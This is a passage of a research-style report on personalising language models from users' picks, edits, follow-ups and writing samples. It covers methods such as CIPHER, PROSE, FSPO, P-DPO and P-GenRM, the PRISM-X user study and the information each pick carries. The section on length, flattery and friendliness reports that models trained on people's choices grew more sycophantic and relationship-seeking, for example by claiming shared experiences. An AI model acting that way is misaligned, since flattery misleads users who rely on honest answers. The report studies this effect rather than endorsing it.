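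Email drafts have the same problem. If a chatbot always offers the woman two long emails and she always picks the warmer one, a hundred picks are strong evidence that she prefers warmth, but they do not show whether she would prefer a short email. A reward model would still score a short email, but without support from her picks.

Her edits can fill some of this gap. If she cuts a long email down to two sentences, she gives the system a draft that was not among its suggestions.

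### Learning from edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built a method called CIPHER that turns edits into written descriptions of a user's preferences. It leaves the language model's parameters alone and works in four steps:

1. The system looks up the preferences it inferred from the most similar earlier tasks (up to five) and asks a language model to combine them.
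2. It adds the combined description to the prompt and writes a draft.
3. The user edits the draft, or leaves it alone.
4. If the edits are substantial, the language model writes a description of the preference that would explain them, and the system stores it for later. If the edits are small, the system stores the description it has just used.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 simulating the user. The simulated user had different preferences for different kinds of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and an informal tone for emails to friends. Compared with a system that learned nothing, the best versions of CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails.

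The experiment also shows that inferring one taste from everything a person does can do harm, as when a system applies a preference for bullet points to a children's story. Two simpler methods learned a single description of the person's taste for all documents. They helped with emails, but increased the amount of editing that summaries needed by 20% and 35% compared with no learning.

A system could need fewer edits even when it identified the user's preferences less accurately. The version of CIPHER that needed the least editing on emails matched the right preference only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another version matched it 49% of the time but needed about 50% more editing.

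People took part in only two small checks. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries and preferred CIPHER's to the best rival method's 73% of the time. Three others edited summaries to match preferences the researchers gave them. Neither check tested whether CIPHER can discover what a real person likes.

### Learning from writing samples

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* that edits have a drawback, because the draft influences the user's final text. Someone who starts from a long email may cut it in half and stop there, although they would have written three lines on their own. An unedited draft is also hard to interpret, because it may match all of the user's preferences or only enough of them for the user to accept it.

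PROSE learns from texts that users wrote without a draft. For each text, it writes its own version, compares it with the user's, revises its description of the user's preferences and tries again, up to five times in the experiments. It then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and drops any that the user's other texts don't support.

The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate the user and scored each method on a scale from 0 (no knowledge of the user's preferences) to 100 (the true preferences in the prompt). PROSE averaged about 73 across four language models, and CIPHER about 40. CIPHER with PROSE's better-worded prompts averaged about 61, so most of the gain came from the wording. The researchers had also adapted CIPHER to learn from writing samples, so the result doesn't show that samples are better than edits.

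Putting the user's earlier texts into the prompt scored about 84, and combining this with PROSE scored about 88. The written description takes up about a tenth of the space, and the user can read and correct it. When 16 people judged texts written for preset preferences, the combined method beat using the earlier texts alone 69% of the time.

### Learning from follow-up messages

People who dislike an answer often say what to change, as in "make it shorter". Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, use such messages without turning them into a written description. When a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. UPSHIFT subtracts the average hidden state of the first answer in a conversation from that of a later answer, and then averages these differences over the user's conversations:

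direction = average of (state of later answer − state of first answer)

When the user asks something new, the system adds a multiple of this direction to the model's hidden states. This shifts the new answer in the same way that the user's earlier complaints shifted previous answers.

The two options here are the answers before and after the complaint, but the user never compared them. A user who writes "make it shorter" about an email has seen only the first version and hopes the next will be better. The second may be short but rude. A follow-up may also just move on to the next part of the task. UPSHIFT assumes that follow-ups improve answers on average, and that the peculiarities of individual conversations mostly cancel out over many.

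The researchers tested this on 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. A language model played each user in 60 conversations, and another model, which could see the profile, judged answers on ten new topics. They reported the results as Elo ratings, which come from chess and work much like Bradley–Terry scores. The best setting raised the average rating from 1364 to 1605 for a smaller model and from 1342 to 1592 for a larger one. By the standard Elo formula, with gaps of this size, the higher-rated version would win about 80% of comparisons.

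For five of the users, the researchers also tried directions learned from other users. The user's own direction did better, but only by 32 to 72 points on the smaller model and 37 to 105 on the larger one, depending on the setting. The total gains were about 240 and 250 points. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the gain came from changes that most of the simulated users wanted, which a developer could make for everyone.

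The LinkedIn profiles also contained nothing about what kind of answers their owners prefer, so the simulated tastes were a language model's guesses. The test shows that UPSHIFT can pick up a consistent pattern of complaints, but not that real people complain so consistently. A single direction also can't represent someone who wants short emails but long explanations.

### Picking a draft in order to edit it

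Writers accept drafts they like, as this report has assumed so far, but they also accept drafts they can turn into something else. Suppose the short email is worth 1 to the woman as it stands and the long one 0, but the long one contains a well-phrased proposal to meet another week. A short email with that proposal would be worth 2. On the same scale, the effort of cutting the long email down to this is 0.5, and the effort of adding a proposal to the short one is 1. The long email is therefore worth 1.5 as raw material, and the short one is still worth 1. She picks the long email 62% of the time, compared with 27% if she had to send it unchanged. A system that logs only her pick learns that she likes long emails, although she means to send a short one.

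*CoAuthor* (2022) recorded 1,445 sessions in which 63 people wrote stories and essays with GPT-3. Writers could press a key to get five suggestions for continuing the text. They accepted one of the five 72.3% of the time, but wrote 72.6% of the final text themselves. One writer accepted a sentence with a misspelled word and then corrected the spelling.

Some suggestions were useful for a single detail. In the stories, 13% of accepted suggestions introduced a new name for a person, place or other thing, and writers later reused 20% of those names. One writer was looking for a stereotypical name for a rich athlete and was delighted when GPT-3 suggested Chadwick. The researchers note that even a dismissed suggestion can give a writer an idea, in which case a log would record a rejection even though the suggestion helped.

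*Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) observed people writing in a second language and found similar habits. The writers borrowed words and phrases from suggestions, and sometimes accepted one that was close enough to what they had in mind because it saved typing. One participant accepted "trying to figure out" and then typed a different ending.

Acceptance also depends on whether the writer asked for help. Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, had 30 people try an email editor that displayed a list of suggestions whenever they paused for a quarter of a second. It displayed 3,042 lists, and people accepted 455 suggestions, or about 15 for every 100 lists. The CoAuthor figure is nearly five times as high. The two studies used different language models and writing tasks, but CoAuthor's writers had also requested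 every list they saw. Many people in the email study were probably in the middle of a sentence and kept typing, which is weak evidence about the quality of the suggestions.

Twelve of the 30 said the suggestions gave them ideas about what to write, and only one mentioned saving time. In the main study, with 156 people, Buschek and colleagues found that showing several suggestions at once helped people come up with ideas but made writing less efficient. Someone looking for ideas may well pick the most unusual draft and then send something much more ordinary. A developer who wants to learn a user's preferences should therefore log the email the user sends as well as the draft they pick.

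## Learning one person's preferences from their choices

Suppose every user of a chatbot has one of two tastes. People who favour short drafts pick the shorter of two drafts 70% of the time, and people who favour long drafts pick it 30% of the time. The two groups are equally large. When a new user picks a short draft, Bayes' rule gives the probability that she favours short drafts:

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.70

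If her first three picks are all short, the probability is 93%. If she then picks a long draft, it falls to 84%, the same as after two picks. Each short pick multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each long pick divides them by 7/3, so only the difference between the two counts matters.

A few picks teach the system a lot here because there is only one thing to learn. But people may also care about warmth, formality, humour and other features. If a person either likes or dislikes each of ten features, there are 1,024 possible tastes. Ten picks could identify the person's taste if each pick settled one feature for certain. But if picks match the person's taste only 70% of the time, each one carries at most 0.12 bits of information (one bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds). The system would then need more than 80 picks, even with perfectly chosen menus.

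### Borrowing from other people

Developers usually fill the gaps with other people's picks, most simply by changing the starting odds. If 80% of existing users favour short drafts, the developer can start with an 80% probability that a newcomer does too. One short pick then raises that probability to 90%, while one long pick lowers it only to 63%. A newcomer who favours long drafts has to make two more long picks than short ones before the probability falls below 50%. Borrowing therefore helps people with common tastes from the start, but makes unusual tastes slower to learn.

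A developer can also use correlations between tastes. Suppose 80% of people who favour short drafts also favour informal ones, compared with 20% of people who favour long drafts. If a user starts with even odds of favouring short or long drafts and then picks the short one three times out of three, it is 93% likely that she favours short drafts. It is therefore 76% likely that she favours informal ones, even if she has never chosen between drafts that differ in tone.

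When most people agree, however, a personal system has little room to improve on a pooled one. The table shows how often a system writes a draft of the length the user would pick, if it always writes the likelier length:

| Users who favour short drafts | No picks from this user | Three picks | Taste known for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 80% | 62% | 64% | 70% |

In the second row, a single pick is useless because the system should write short drafts even for someone who picked a long one. Three picks change what it writes only if all three were long.

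*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) gives two practical reasons for learning from many users together. There are far too many possible answers to explore with one person, and storing a separate model for everybody is impractical. Personalisation methods therefore share most of what they learn across users and keep only a small record of each person.

### Mixtures of a few shared tastes

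One kind of small record is a set of weights. The developer trains several base reward models and assumes that everybody's utilities are mixtures of their scores:

utility for user i = wᵢ₁ × r₁(draft) + wᵢ₂ × r₂(draft) + …

Suppose r₁ rewards brevity and r₂ rewards warmth. The short email that declines the dinner scores 2 for brevity and 0 for warmth, and the long one scores 0 and 1.5. A woman with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has utilities of 1.6 and 0.3, so she picks the short email 79% of the time. A man with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 has utilities of 0.6 and 1.05, so he picks the short email 39% of the time.

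Such reward models are called low-rank because the table of every user's utility for every draft is the product of two much smaller tables. With 1,000 users, 10,000 drafts and ten base models, the full table has 10 million entries, while the two smaller tables have 110,000 in total. For a new user, the system only has to estimate ten weights, without changing the base models. But if someone's taste is not a mixture of the base models, such as someone who wants every email to rhyme, the model will fit them poorly however many picks they make.

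In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) mention a variant in which the weights are positive and add up to 1, so each user is a blend of a few typical users, or prototypes.

A latent-variable reward model takes an extra input, *z*, which stands for whatever is distinctive about the user. In the example with two tastes, *z* has only two possible values. In a real system it is usually a list of numbers, which a network estimates from the user's picks. A new user has to supply some picks, but the developer doesn't have to retrain the model for her. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) object that methods of this kind need a lot of data, and that one prominent example was tested on very few artificial users, such as one who wanted helpful answers and one who wanted honest ones.

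### A learned embedding for each user

The same idea works without a reward model. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used P-DPO, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons. P-DPO also gives the policy an embedding of the user, a list of numbers that represents the user.

The embedding takes up as much room as ten tokens, the word-sized pieces in which a language model processes text, and the system puts it in front of the request. It does not spell out any words. Training adjusts its numbers directly until they have a useful effect on the output, a technique known as soft prompting. In Kirk and colleagues' version, every embedding is a weighted sum of ten shared blocks:

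e_user = w₁ × V₁ + w₂ × V₂ + … + w₁₀ × V₁₀

The embedding contains tens of thousands of numbers, but ten weights determine all of them once the blocks are fixed. There is also a generic embedding for people whose picks the system has never seen. The loss for each comparison has two parts:

loss = α × L(user's embedding) + (1 − α) × L(generic embedding)

L is the ordinary DPO loss when the policy receives the embedding in brackets. Suppose the woman picked the short email. With her own embedding, the policy's implied score for the short email is 1 higher than for the long one, so L is 0.31. With the generic embedding, it is 0.5 lower, so L is 0.97. Kirk and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives a combined loss of 0.64.

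Her pick therefore makes short emails more likely for her and, to some extent, for strangers. Over many users, the generic embedding comes to reflect what most of them like, and the individual weights can capture how each person differs. With α = 0, her own embedding would have no effect on the loss, and training would be pooled across users.

A new user starts with the generic embedding. To give her a personal one, the developer has to do more training on her picks, although in principle this training could update only her ten weights.

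### Past picks in the prompt

Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) adapts a model to a new user without training it on her data. The prompt contains a few of her past picks, with the requests and the rejected drafts, followed by her new request. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a user would rather spend a birthday having a quiet dinner and watching a film than at a yacht party. When this user asks for a new hobby, the model suggests photography.

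An ordinary language model can do this to some extent, and FSPO trains it to do it better. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose one user from the training data.
2. Put some of that user's picks in the prompt.
3. Take another of the user's comparisons, which is not in the prompt.
4. Adjust the model to favour the draft that the user picked in that comparison.

The user changes from step to step, so the model has to learn how to infer a user's taste from a few picks, rather than learn one person's taste. This is called meta-learning.

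The loss can be the DPO loss or a related one called IPO:

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

Here *h* is the increase in the chosen draft's log-probability during training minus the increase in the rejected draft's. DPO's loss always falls as *h* grows, whereas IPO's is lowest when *h* equals a fixed target, which is 1 if β is 0.5. IPO therefore stops a single uncontradicted pick from pushing *h* towards infinity, as it would under DPO.

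In an optional step, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer. During training, it learns to prefer descriptions closer to the true one. This requires a true description of each user, and Singh and colleagues trained on artificial users whose descriptions they had written.

They describe *N* picks as an *N*-bit representation of a user, which could distinguish up to 2ᴺ tastes. That limit assumes the picks contain no noise. Picks that match the user's taste 70% of the time would convey about an eighth as much information.

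The birthday example also shows the risk of generalising from one topic to another. Someone may want a quiet birthday because of a hard week at work and still want a sociable hobby.

### A written profile that scores drafts

P-GenRM is a generative reward model, meaning it writes out its reasoning before giving a score. It receives some of the user's past picks, any stated preferences, the new request and the candidate drafts. It writes a description of the user for that situation, turns that into weighted criteria and scores each draft against them.

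A new description for each request can reflect how a person's preferences change with the situation. Zhang and colleagues mention a person who likes brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation. A fixed set of ten weights would have to average the two, unless the base reward models also accounted for the setting.

Training has three stages. The model first imitates good examples of this reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for scoring the draft the user picked above the rejected one. It earns a second reward when another AI judges that it has covered preferences the user stated but the model was not shown. The last stage introduces harder comparisons and drops the second reward.

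To reduce errors, P-GenRM can produce several descriptions of the same user and average the resulting scores. It can also group users with similar descriptions and score the drafts as the most similar users would. The final score is the user's average plus the average for these similar users.

Suppose three descriptions of the woman give the short email an average score of 7 and the long email 6, while her neighbours give them 4.5 and 7.5. The totals are 11.5 and 13.5, so the formula chooses the long email. It gives the neighbours as much weight as her, however many picks she has made. Under Bayes' rule, other people's influence would fade as her own picks accumulated.

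Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.31% on tests of personalised reward models, and a further 3% from averaging over descriptions and neighbours. The 3% figure combines both kinds of averaging, so it does not show how much the neighbours contribute.

The methods ask for different things from a new user:

| Method | What the system keeps about her | What she must supply |
|---|---|---|
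| Low-rank reward model | One weight for each base model | Enough picks to estimate the weights |
| Latent-variable reward model | An estimate of *z* | Some picks, but no new training |
| P-DPO | Ten weights | Picks and new training; the generic embedding until then |
| FSPO | The picks themselves | A few picks to go in each prompt |
| P-GenRM | Picks and any stated preferences | A few picks, with similar users filling the gaps |

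### The same people, two years later

Training a model on one person's choices is worthwhile only if that person prefers the result. Kirk and colleagues tested this with participants from PRISM, a dataset collected in 2023. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models. For each opening message, participants saw up to four answers and rated them on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They then continued with the model they had rated highest. PRISM contains about 68,000 ratings, an average of 46 per person, and each person's description of how an AI should behave.

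In September 2025, 530 of these people, born in 52 countries, came back to compare four models:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model with no extra training.
- The pooled model was the base model after ordinary DPO on everybody's PRISM choices.
- The personal model was the base model after P-DPO on the same choices, with each participant's own embedding.
- The prompted model received a written account of the participant. Depending on the participant, this was either basic demographic facts or those facts plus the participant's own description and a summary by GPT-4o. Half the participants got the 8-billion-parameter Llama and half got a 70-billion-parameter one.

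Each participant held four sets of conversations: one on any subject, one on their values, one on a controversial topic and one on their emotional wellbeing, a subject PRISM had not covered. Participants did not know which model was which, and the models appeared in random positions on the screen. Participants first picked the best of four answers to their opening message. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them from 0 to 100 and saying how much they would pay for each.

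| Model | Share of first picks | Odds of being picked, relative to base | Rating, relative to base | Weekly price, relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | 1.46 | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Each model would have got 25% of first picks by chance. Training on PRISM choices clearly helped, and it helped on emotional wellbeing too, but most of the benefit came from pooled training. Of the first picks that went to either the personal or the pooled model, the personal one got 53%. This difference was borderline significant (p = 0.045, or 0.054 after correction for multiple tests).

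After the full conversations, the personal model ranked above the pooled one about 51% of the time, with a 95% interval from 49% to 53%. Only the ratings still differed significantly, by 1.46 points out of 100.

Technical failures make this small gap less certain. About 6.7% of conversations had errors, and the pooled model had the most. Without a correction for these errors, the odds relative to base are 1.50 for the personal model and 1.22 for the pooled one, which would make the personal model look much better.

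Participants did not recognise the personal model much more often than they preferred it. When asked which answer felt most personalised, they picked the one they liked best 79.4% of the time, and their picks did not differ significantly between the personal and pooled models. A good answer may feel personal even if it uses no information about the person.

### Why the personal model gained so little

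The simplest explanation is that people largely agree, as in the second row of the earlier table. If most participants like clear, specific answers, a model trained on everyone's choices together can learn this without information about who made each choice.

Kirk and colleagues suggest another explanation. A pooled model can learn which kinds of answer suit which kinds of request. If the participants returned with the same interests and writing style as in 2023, their messages gave the pooled model information about them, so it was already partly personalised.

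The personal model may also have had too little data or too few weights. Forty-six ratings are many more than most products would collect from a new user, but they covered different topics and answers from many models, and ten weights may not be enough to capture what was distinctive about each person. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It tested one method, which gained little from individual data, and a better method might gain more.

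The pooled model is an essential comparison. In the final rankings, the personal model beat the base model 59% of the time, and the pooled model beat the base model 58% of the time. If Kirk and colleagues had compared the personal model only with the base model, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from personalisation.

### Length, flattery and friendliness

The participants rewarded length, among other things. First answers averaged 355 characters for the two trained models, 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being picked. At that rate, the 49-character gap between the trained models and the base model would multiply the odds by 1.25, which is most of the pooled model's advantage over the base model.

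When Kirk and colleagues controlled for answer length, the odds of being picked first fell to 1.02 for the pooled model and 1.14 for the personal one. The personal model's remaining advantage was barely significant, but they take this as a sign that individual embeddings capture more than a liking for longer answers. The final rankings support this less well, because both models had odds of 1.19 after the same correction.

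Whether to correct for length is also debatable. An extra sentence may contain the detail the person wanted, and correcting for length would then remove a real improvement. But a developer who only wants answers to be a sentence longer can ask for that in the prompt without using anyone's picks.

Kirk and colleagues also had an AI grader, GPT-5.4, score the conversations on several traits from 1 to 10. They then estimated how each trait was related to people's ratings, holding the other traits and length constant:

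| Trait | Change in the trained models | Rating points for each extra point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |

Sycophancy here means excessive agreement, unearned flattery and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking means acting like a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough idea of how much each trait contributed to the trained models' ratings: 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking.

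The models therefore became both more useful and more flattering, and people's choices favoured both traits. These are correlations, so a third quality could explain some of them, but they fit a simple mechanism in which people's choices slightly favour a trait and training amplifies it. The increases were measured by comparing both trained models with the two untrained ones, so they do not show that personalisation itself makes a model more sycophantic.

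### What people said and what they did

Products usually have more behavioural data than explicit judgments, so Kirk and colleagues recorded which model each participant wrote to first after seeing the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each one. These measures picked the same top model as explicit measures only 30–39% of the time, compared with about 25% for two unrelated measures. Ratings and price bids, both explicit measures, agreed 72.3% of the time.

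This low agreement is not surprising, since a person may write more to a model because it is interesting or because it has misunderstood them. On average, participants' behaviour slightly favoured the personal model. They were more likely to write to it first than to the base model, with odds of 1.14, and wrote it about 13 more characters. A company comparing two models across thousands of users might detect such a difference, but one person's behaviour is a poor substitute for their picks.

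The participants also found methods that learn from stated preferences or ratings more acceptable (74 out of 100 on average) than methods that use demographics, chat history, psychological traits or physical reactions (about 53).

When participants saw the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences, though 47% changed something when given the chance to revise it. The high agreement is encouraging for systems that store written profiles, but people can easily agree with their own general statement that an AI should be honest and polite.

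### How far PRISM-X can be generalised

The prompted model did badly, but this does not rule out personalising with prompts. Kirk and colleagues used small open models and did not optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with the most capable models. Much of the prompted model's disadvantage also came from its shorter answers. The embedding does have the advantage of taking up only 10 tokens, while the written accounts averaged 175 tokens for demographics alone and 581 with the summary.

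PRISM had told its models to keep answers under 50 words, and the new experiment asked for around 50. Choices between such short answers can reveal little about whether a person prefers long or short drafts. The woman's two emails could differ more than any pair of answers the personal model had learned from.

The training data was also almost two years old and contained answers from 2023 models. The participants' habits had changed too, with 32% using language models every day in 2025, up from 5% in 2023. A system that learned from last week's picks might predict tastes better, though it would have fewer picks to learn from.

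The study's participants were mostly White and Western, and many spoke English as a first language. If people in this group agree with each other more than people in general do, the study understates the value of personalisation. Three of the four conversations also had assigned themes, and someone discussing a controversy may have quite different preferences from someone who needs an email ready to send.

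### Testing on simulated users

Experiments like PRISM-X are slow and expensive, so researchers often develop personalisation methods with simulated users. In PersonalLLM, Zollo and colleagues took 10 existing reward models and gave each simulated user random weights for them. A user's score for an answer is the weighted sum of the 10 models' scores, as in a low-rank reward model. The simulated users scored eight answers to each of 10,402 prompts. Capable models wrote all the answers, so that people could reasonably disagree about which was best.

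Zollo and colleagues' users disagreed more than users created the common way, by having a model play people with various written descriptions. One answer won a majority of votes on about half the prompts with Zollo and colleagues' users, compared with nearly 90% with the written descriptions.

Simulated users can disagree with one another without being realistic, and Zollo and colleagues do not claim to depict human behaviour with high fidelity. Their benchmark can test whether a method recovers tastes from few picks, but it favours low-rank methods because every simulated taste is a mixture of ten parts. A method's success on it therefore cannot show that real tastes have this form.

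Singh and colleagues used simulated people for training as well as testing. They generated over a million comparisons and found that the data had to be varied and consistent. To get variety, they had a model list different points of view on a question and write an answer from each. They made the data more consistent by adding details to any description of a person that was too vague to determine a choice. For instance, they added a preference for hands-on experience to the description of a young woman who likes local festivals, which settled whether she would rather learn marketing by helping small businesses or by writing a blog.

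FSPO beat an unpersonalised model 87% of the time with synthetic users, averaged over three kinds of task, and 70% of the time with real people, who judged answers to open-ended questions. Because the tasks differed, the drop cannot all be attributed to the change of judges. The 70% result is still good evidence that training on synthetic users can help real people.

FSPO's 70% win rate is not directly comparable with P-DPO's 51%, because FSPO was compared with an unpersonalised model and P-DPO with a model trained on pooled data. P-DPO beat its own unpersonalised base model 59% of the time. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same people, with the same language model and against a pooled model trained on the same data.

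Kirk and colleagues measured how well simulated users match the choices of the people they imitate. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics and self-descriptions and had it rank the four models on their behalf. Its top choice matched the participant's in 40.1% of trials when it judged the participant's own conversations, but in only 32.3% when it held its own, not far above the 25% expected by chance.

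People's own judgments are not perfectly consistent either. A participant's highest-rated model was also their top-ranked model 68.8% of the time. Both judgments came from the same trial, at most a few minutes apart, so this figure does not measure test–retest agreement, but it gives a rough ceiling for the simulators, which fell well below it.

The same simulators' overall scores for the four models correlated with the human scores at 0.98 and 0.99, although each correlation rests on only four points. When GPT-4o judged the human conversations, it also ranked the pooled model above the personal one, the reverse of people's ranking. A simulator can therefore show that training helps but give the wrong result on whether personalisation adds anything.

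Some of GPT-4o's errors came from position bias, which is unrelated to taste. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the model in the last position best 7.2% of the time. For people, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. Researchers can average out this bias by randomising the order, but that will not make a simulator predict an individual's preferences accurately.

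The conversations also differed. Simulated users tended to discuss subjects such as remote work and universal basic income, while people also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. On a ten-point scale of sycophancy toward the models, simulated users scored 3.4 and people scored 1.2.

This changed how the models behaved. When a real person became more agreeable, the trained models tended to become more sycophantic in their next reply, but when a simulated user did, the models became slightly less sycophantic. A developer who tested only on simulated users could therefore miss how real users and models reinforce each other's flattery. Kirk and colleagues point out that newer simulators are more sophisticated than GPT-4o with a written description, so these error rates apply to a common method, not to simulation in general.

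## Which feature a choice was about, and which drafts to show next

The woman's short email was plain and the long one was warm. Suppose the short one also began with "Hi" and the long one with "Dear". Her click on the short email could mean that she likes brevity, a plain tone, an informal greeting or some combination of these. To write her next email, a system has to estimate how much each feature influenced her choice.

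Ordinary training on comparisons credits all of these differences. Suppose a system scores a draft by adding up the weights of its features, and every weight starts at 0. Both drafts then score 0, so the system gives her pick a probability of 0.5, and one training step of size 1 raises the weights for brevity, plainness and "Hi" by 0.5 each. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model treats all differences as equally plausible causes of a choice, whereas people use what they know about the world. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, not a name that comes early in the alphabet.

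*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) divides the credit from ratings in a similar way. Its system summarises product reviews for a shopper. When the shopper rates a summary above their usual level, each theme gains weight in proportion to its share of the summary. This can separate the themes only if their proportions vary between summaries. If durability and price always appear in the same proportions, the ratings cannot show which one the shopper cares about.

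### Three features and one pick

To see how much a pick can reveal, suppose the woman either likes or dislikes each of three features (brevity, a plain tone and "Hi"), with even odds for each. That gives eight possible tastes. Suppose also that the features matter equally and that she always picks the draft with more of what she likes.

If she picks the short, plain "Hi" email over the long, warm "Dear" one, she must like at least two of the three features: brevity, plainness and "Hi". Four combinations of tastes remain possible, and three of them include a liking for brevity. The probability that she likes brevity therefore rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the probabilities for the other two features rise by the same amount.

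The system could instead show her two emails that differ only in length. Her pick then settles whether she likes brevity but leaves the other two features at 1/2.

| Drafts differ in | Tastes left | Likes brevity | Likes a plain tone | Likes "Hi" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | 4 of 8 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Length only | 4 of 8 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Each pair halves the number of possible tastes, so it gives one bit of information and leaves the system with a one in four chance of getting all three features right in the next email. If partial success counts, the pair that differs in everything is slightly better, because repeating the email she picked gets 2.25 features right on average, compared with 2 after the pair that differs only in length.

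Three picks are enough to identify her taste with either kind of pair. The system can ask about one feature at a time, or it can show these three pairs:

- short, plain, "Hi" against long, warm, "Dear"
- short, plain, "Dear" against long, warm, "Hi"
- short, warm, "Hi" against long, plain, "Dear"

Each of the eight tastes leads to a different set of answers. A pair that differs in exactly two features gives less information, only half a bit, because half the time she likes one feature of each draft and has to pick at random. A "tie" button would raise that to 1.5 bits.

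### How many bits a pick can carry

The entropy of a comparison measures how uncertain its result is. If the system predicts that she will pick the first draft with probability *p*, the entropy in bits is:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A comparison between two drafts has an entropy of 1 bit if the person is equally likely to pick either one. The entropy falls to 0.84 bits if the system can predict the pick with 73% confidence, and to 0.29 bits at 95%. Three comparisons at 95% therefore provide less information than one even comparison.

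Entropy is only an upper limit on what the system can learn about her taste. If she doesn't care which of two nearly identical emails she gets, her pick is completely unpredictable and teaches the system nothing. To allow for this, the system subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if it knew her taste:

information = H(predicted pick) − average H(pick, given her taste)

The earlier figure of 0.12 bits, for picks that match a person's taste 70% of the time, is 1 − 0.88.

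### When similar drafts help

In the three-feature example, developers gain nothing by following the common advice to show people drafts that are as similar as possible, so that each pick is about one feature. Any advantage must come from something the example leaves out.

Noise is one candidate, but it can favour either design. Suppose each feature she likes adds 1 to a draft's utility, and her picks follow the Bradley–Terry model. The pair that differs only in length now gives 0.16 bits, and the pair that differs in everything gives 0.30, because noise is less likely to change her pick when the drafts' utilities are further apart. However, some of the noise may cancel when the drafts are similar, as Thurstone's law allows. If that halves the noise for the pair that differs only in length, that pair gives 0.47 bits and becomes the better choice.

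Differences that the system doesn't record are a stronger reason to show similar drafts. Suppose the two emails also differ in two such ways, whether they give an excuse and whether they mention the last dinner. If she weighs all five differences equally and without noise, her pick raises the probability that she likes brevity to only 69%. It gives 0.39 bits of information about the three recorded features, compared with 1 bit if the unrecorded differences were absent. A pair that differs only in length still gives a full bit.

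Pairs of similar drafts also make it easier to explain what the system has learned. After the pair that differs only in length, it can tell her that she seems to prefer short emails, whereas after the other pair it can tell her only that she seems to like at least two things out of three.

But to make similar pairs, the developer has to know which features matter and produce drafts that differ in only one of them. Changing only one feature is hard with a language model, because shortening an email often makes it less warm.

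### Choosing the next pair

A system can also use a person's earlier picks to choose which drafts to show next. In active learning, it keeps a probability for each possible taste, calculates how informative each available pair would be and shows the most informative one. After the woman has picked short emails several times, it stops varying the length and shows her two short emails with different tones.

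The best rule for choosing pairs may depend on how noisy the picks are. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) simulated judges comparing items such as school essays. With low to moderate noise, choosing pairs by entropy recovered the true ranking best. With the most noise, choosing the pair whose result was expected to separate the items' estimated scores most clearly worked better. A plausible reason is that a very noisy judge's picks are hard to predict even when the system knows a lot about the essays.

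They also found that replacing 30% of the results with random choices did little harm to the ranking at moderate noise, so an occasional stray click need not ruin this kind of system. But they cite Bramley's warning that choosing pairs adaptively can inflate the usual measures of reliability, so a developer should not rely on those measures alone.

A user who wants an email may not want to read unhelpful drafts, even if choosing between them would teach the model about the user's preferences. Duelling bandits are a way of studying this trade-off. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. In the standard version, a gambler has to divide their plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might be better. In the duelling version, the gambler chooses two machines at a time and learns only which one did better.

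Some of these methods are designed to find the best draft with as few questions as possible. Others are designed to minimise regret, the total amount by which the displayed drafts fall short of the best one available. If three emails have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, showing the best two gives a regret of (1 − 1) + (1 − 0.5), or 0.5, which is the lowest possible because the system must show two different emails. Showing the worst two gives 1.5.

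### Finding a good draft in a few questions

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, built a method called UserAlign that looks for the best draft in a fixed pool. A standard network turns each draft into a list of numbers, and the user's taste is a weight for each number. UserAlign then repeats four steps:

1. It estimates the weights from the picks so far and takes the draft with the highest estimated score as the current favourite.
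2. It searches all the weights that are still possible for a draft that could beat the favourite, and chooses the one that could win by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is small enough, it stops and gives the user the favourite. Otherwise it shows the user both drafts and records the pick.
4. It rules out any weights that would have led to the opposite pick.

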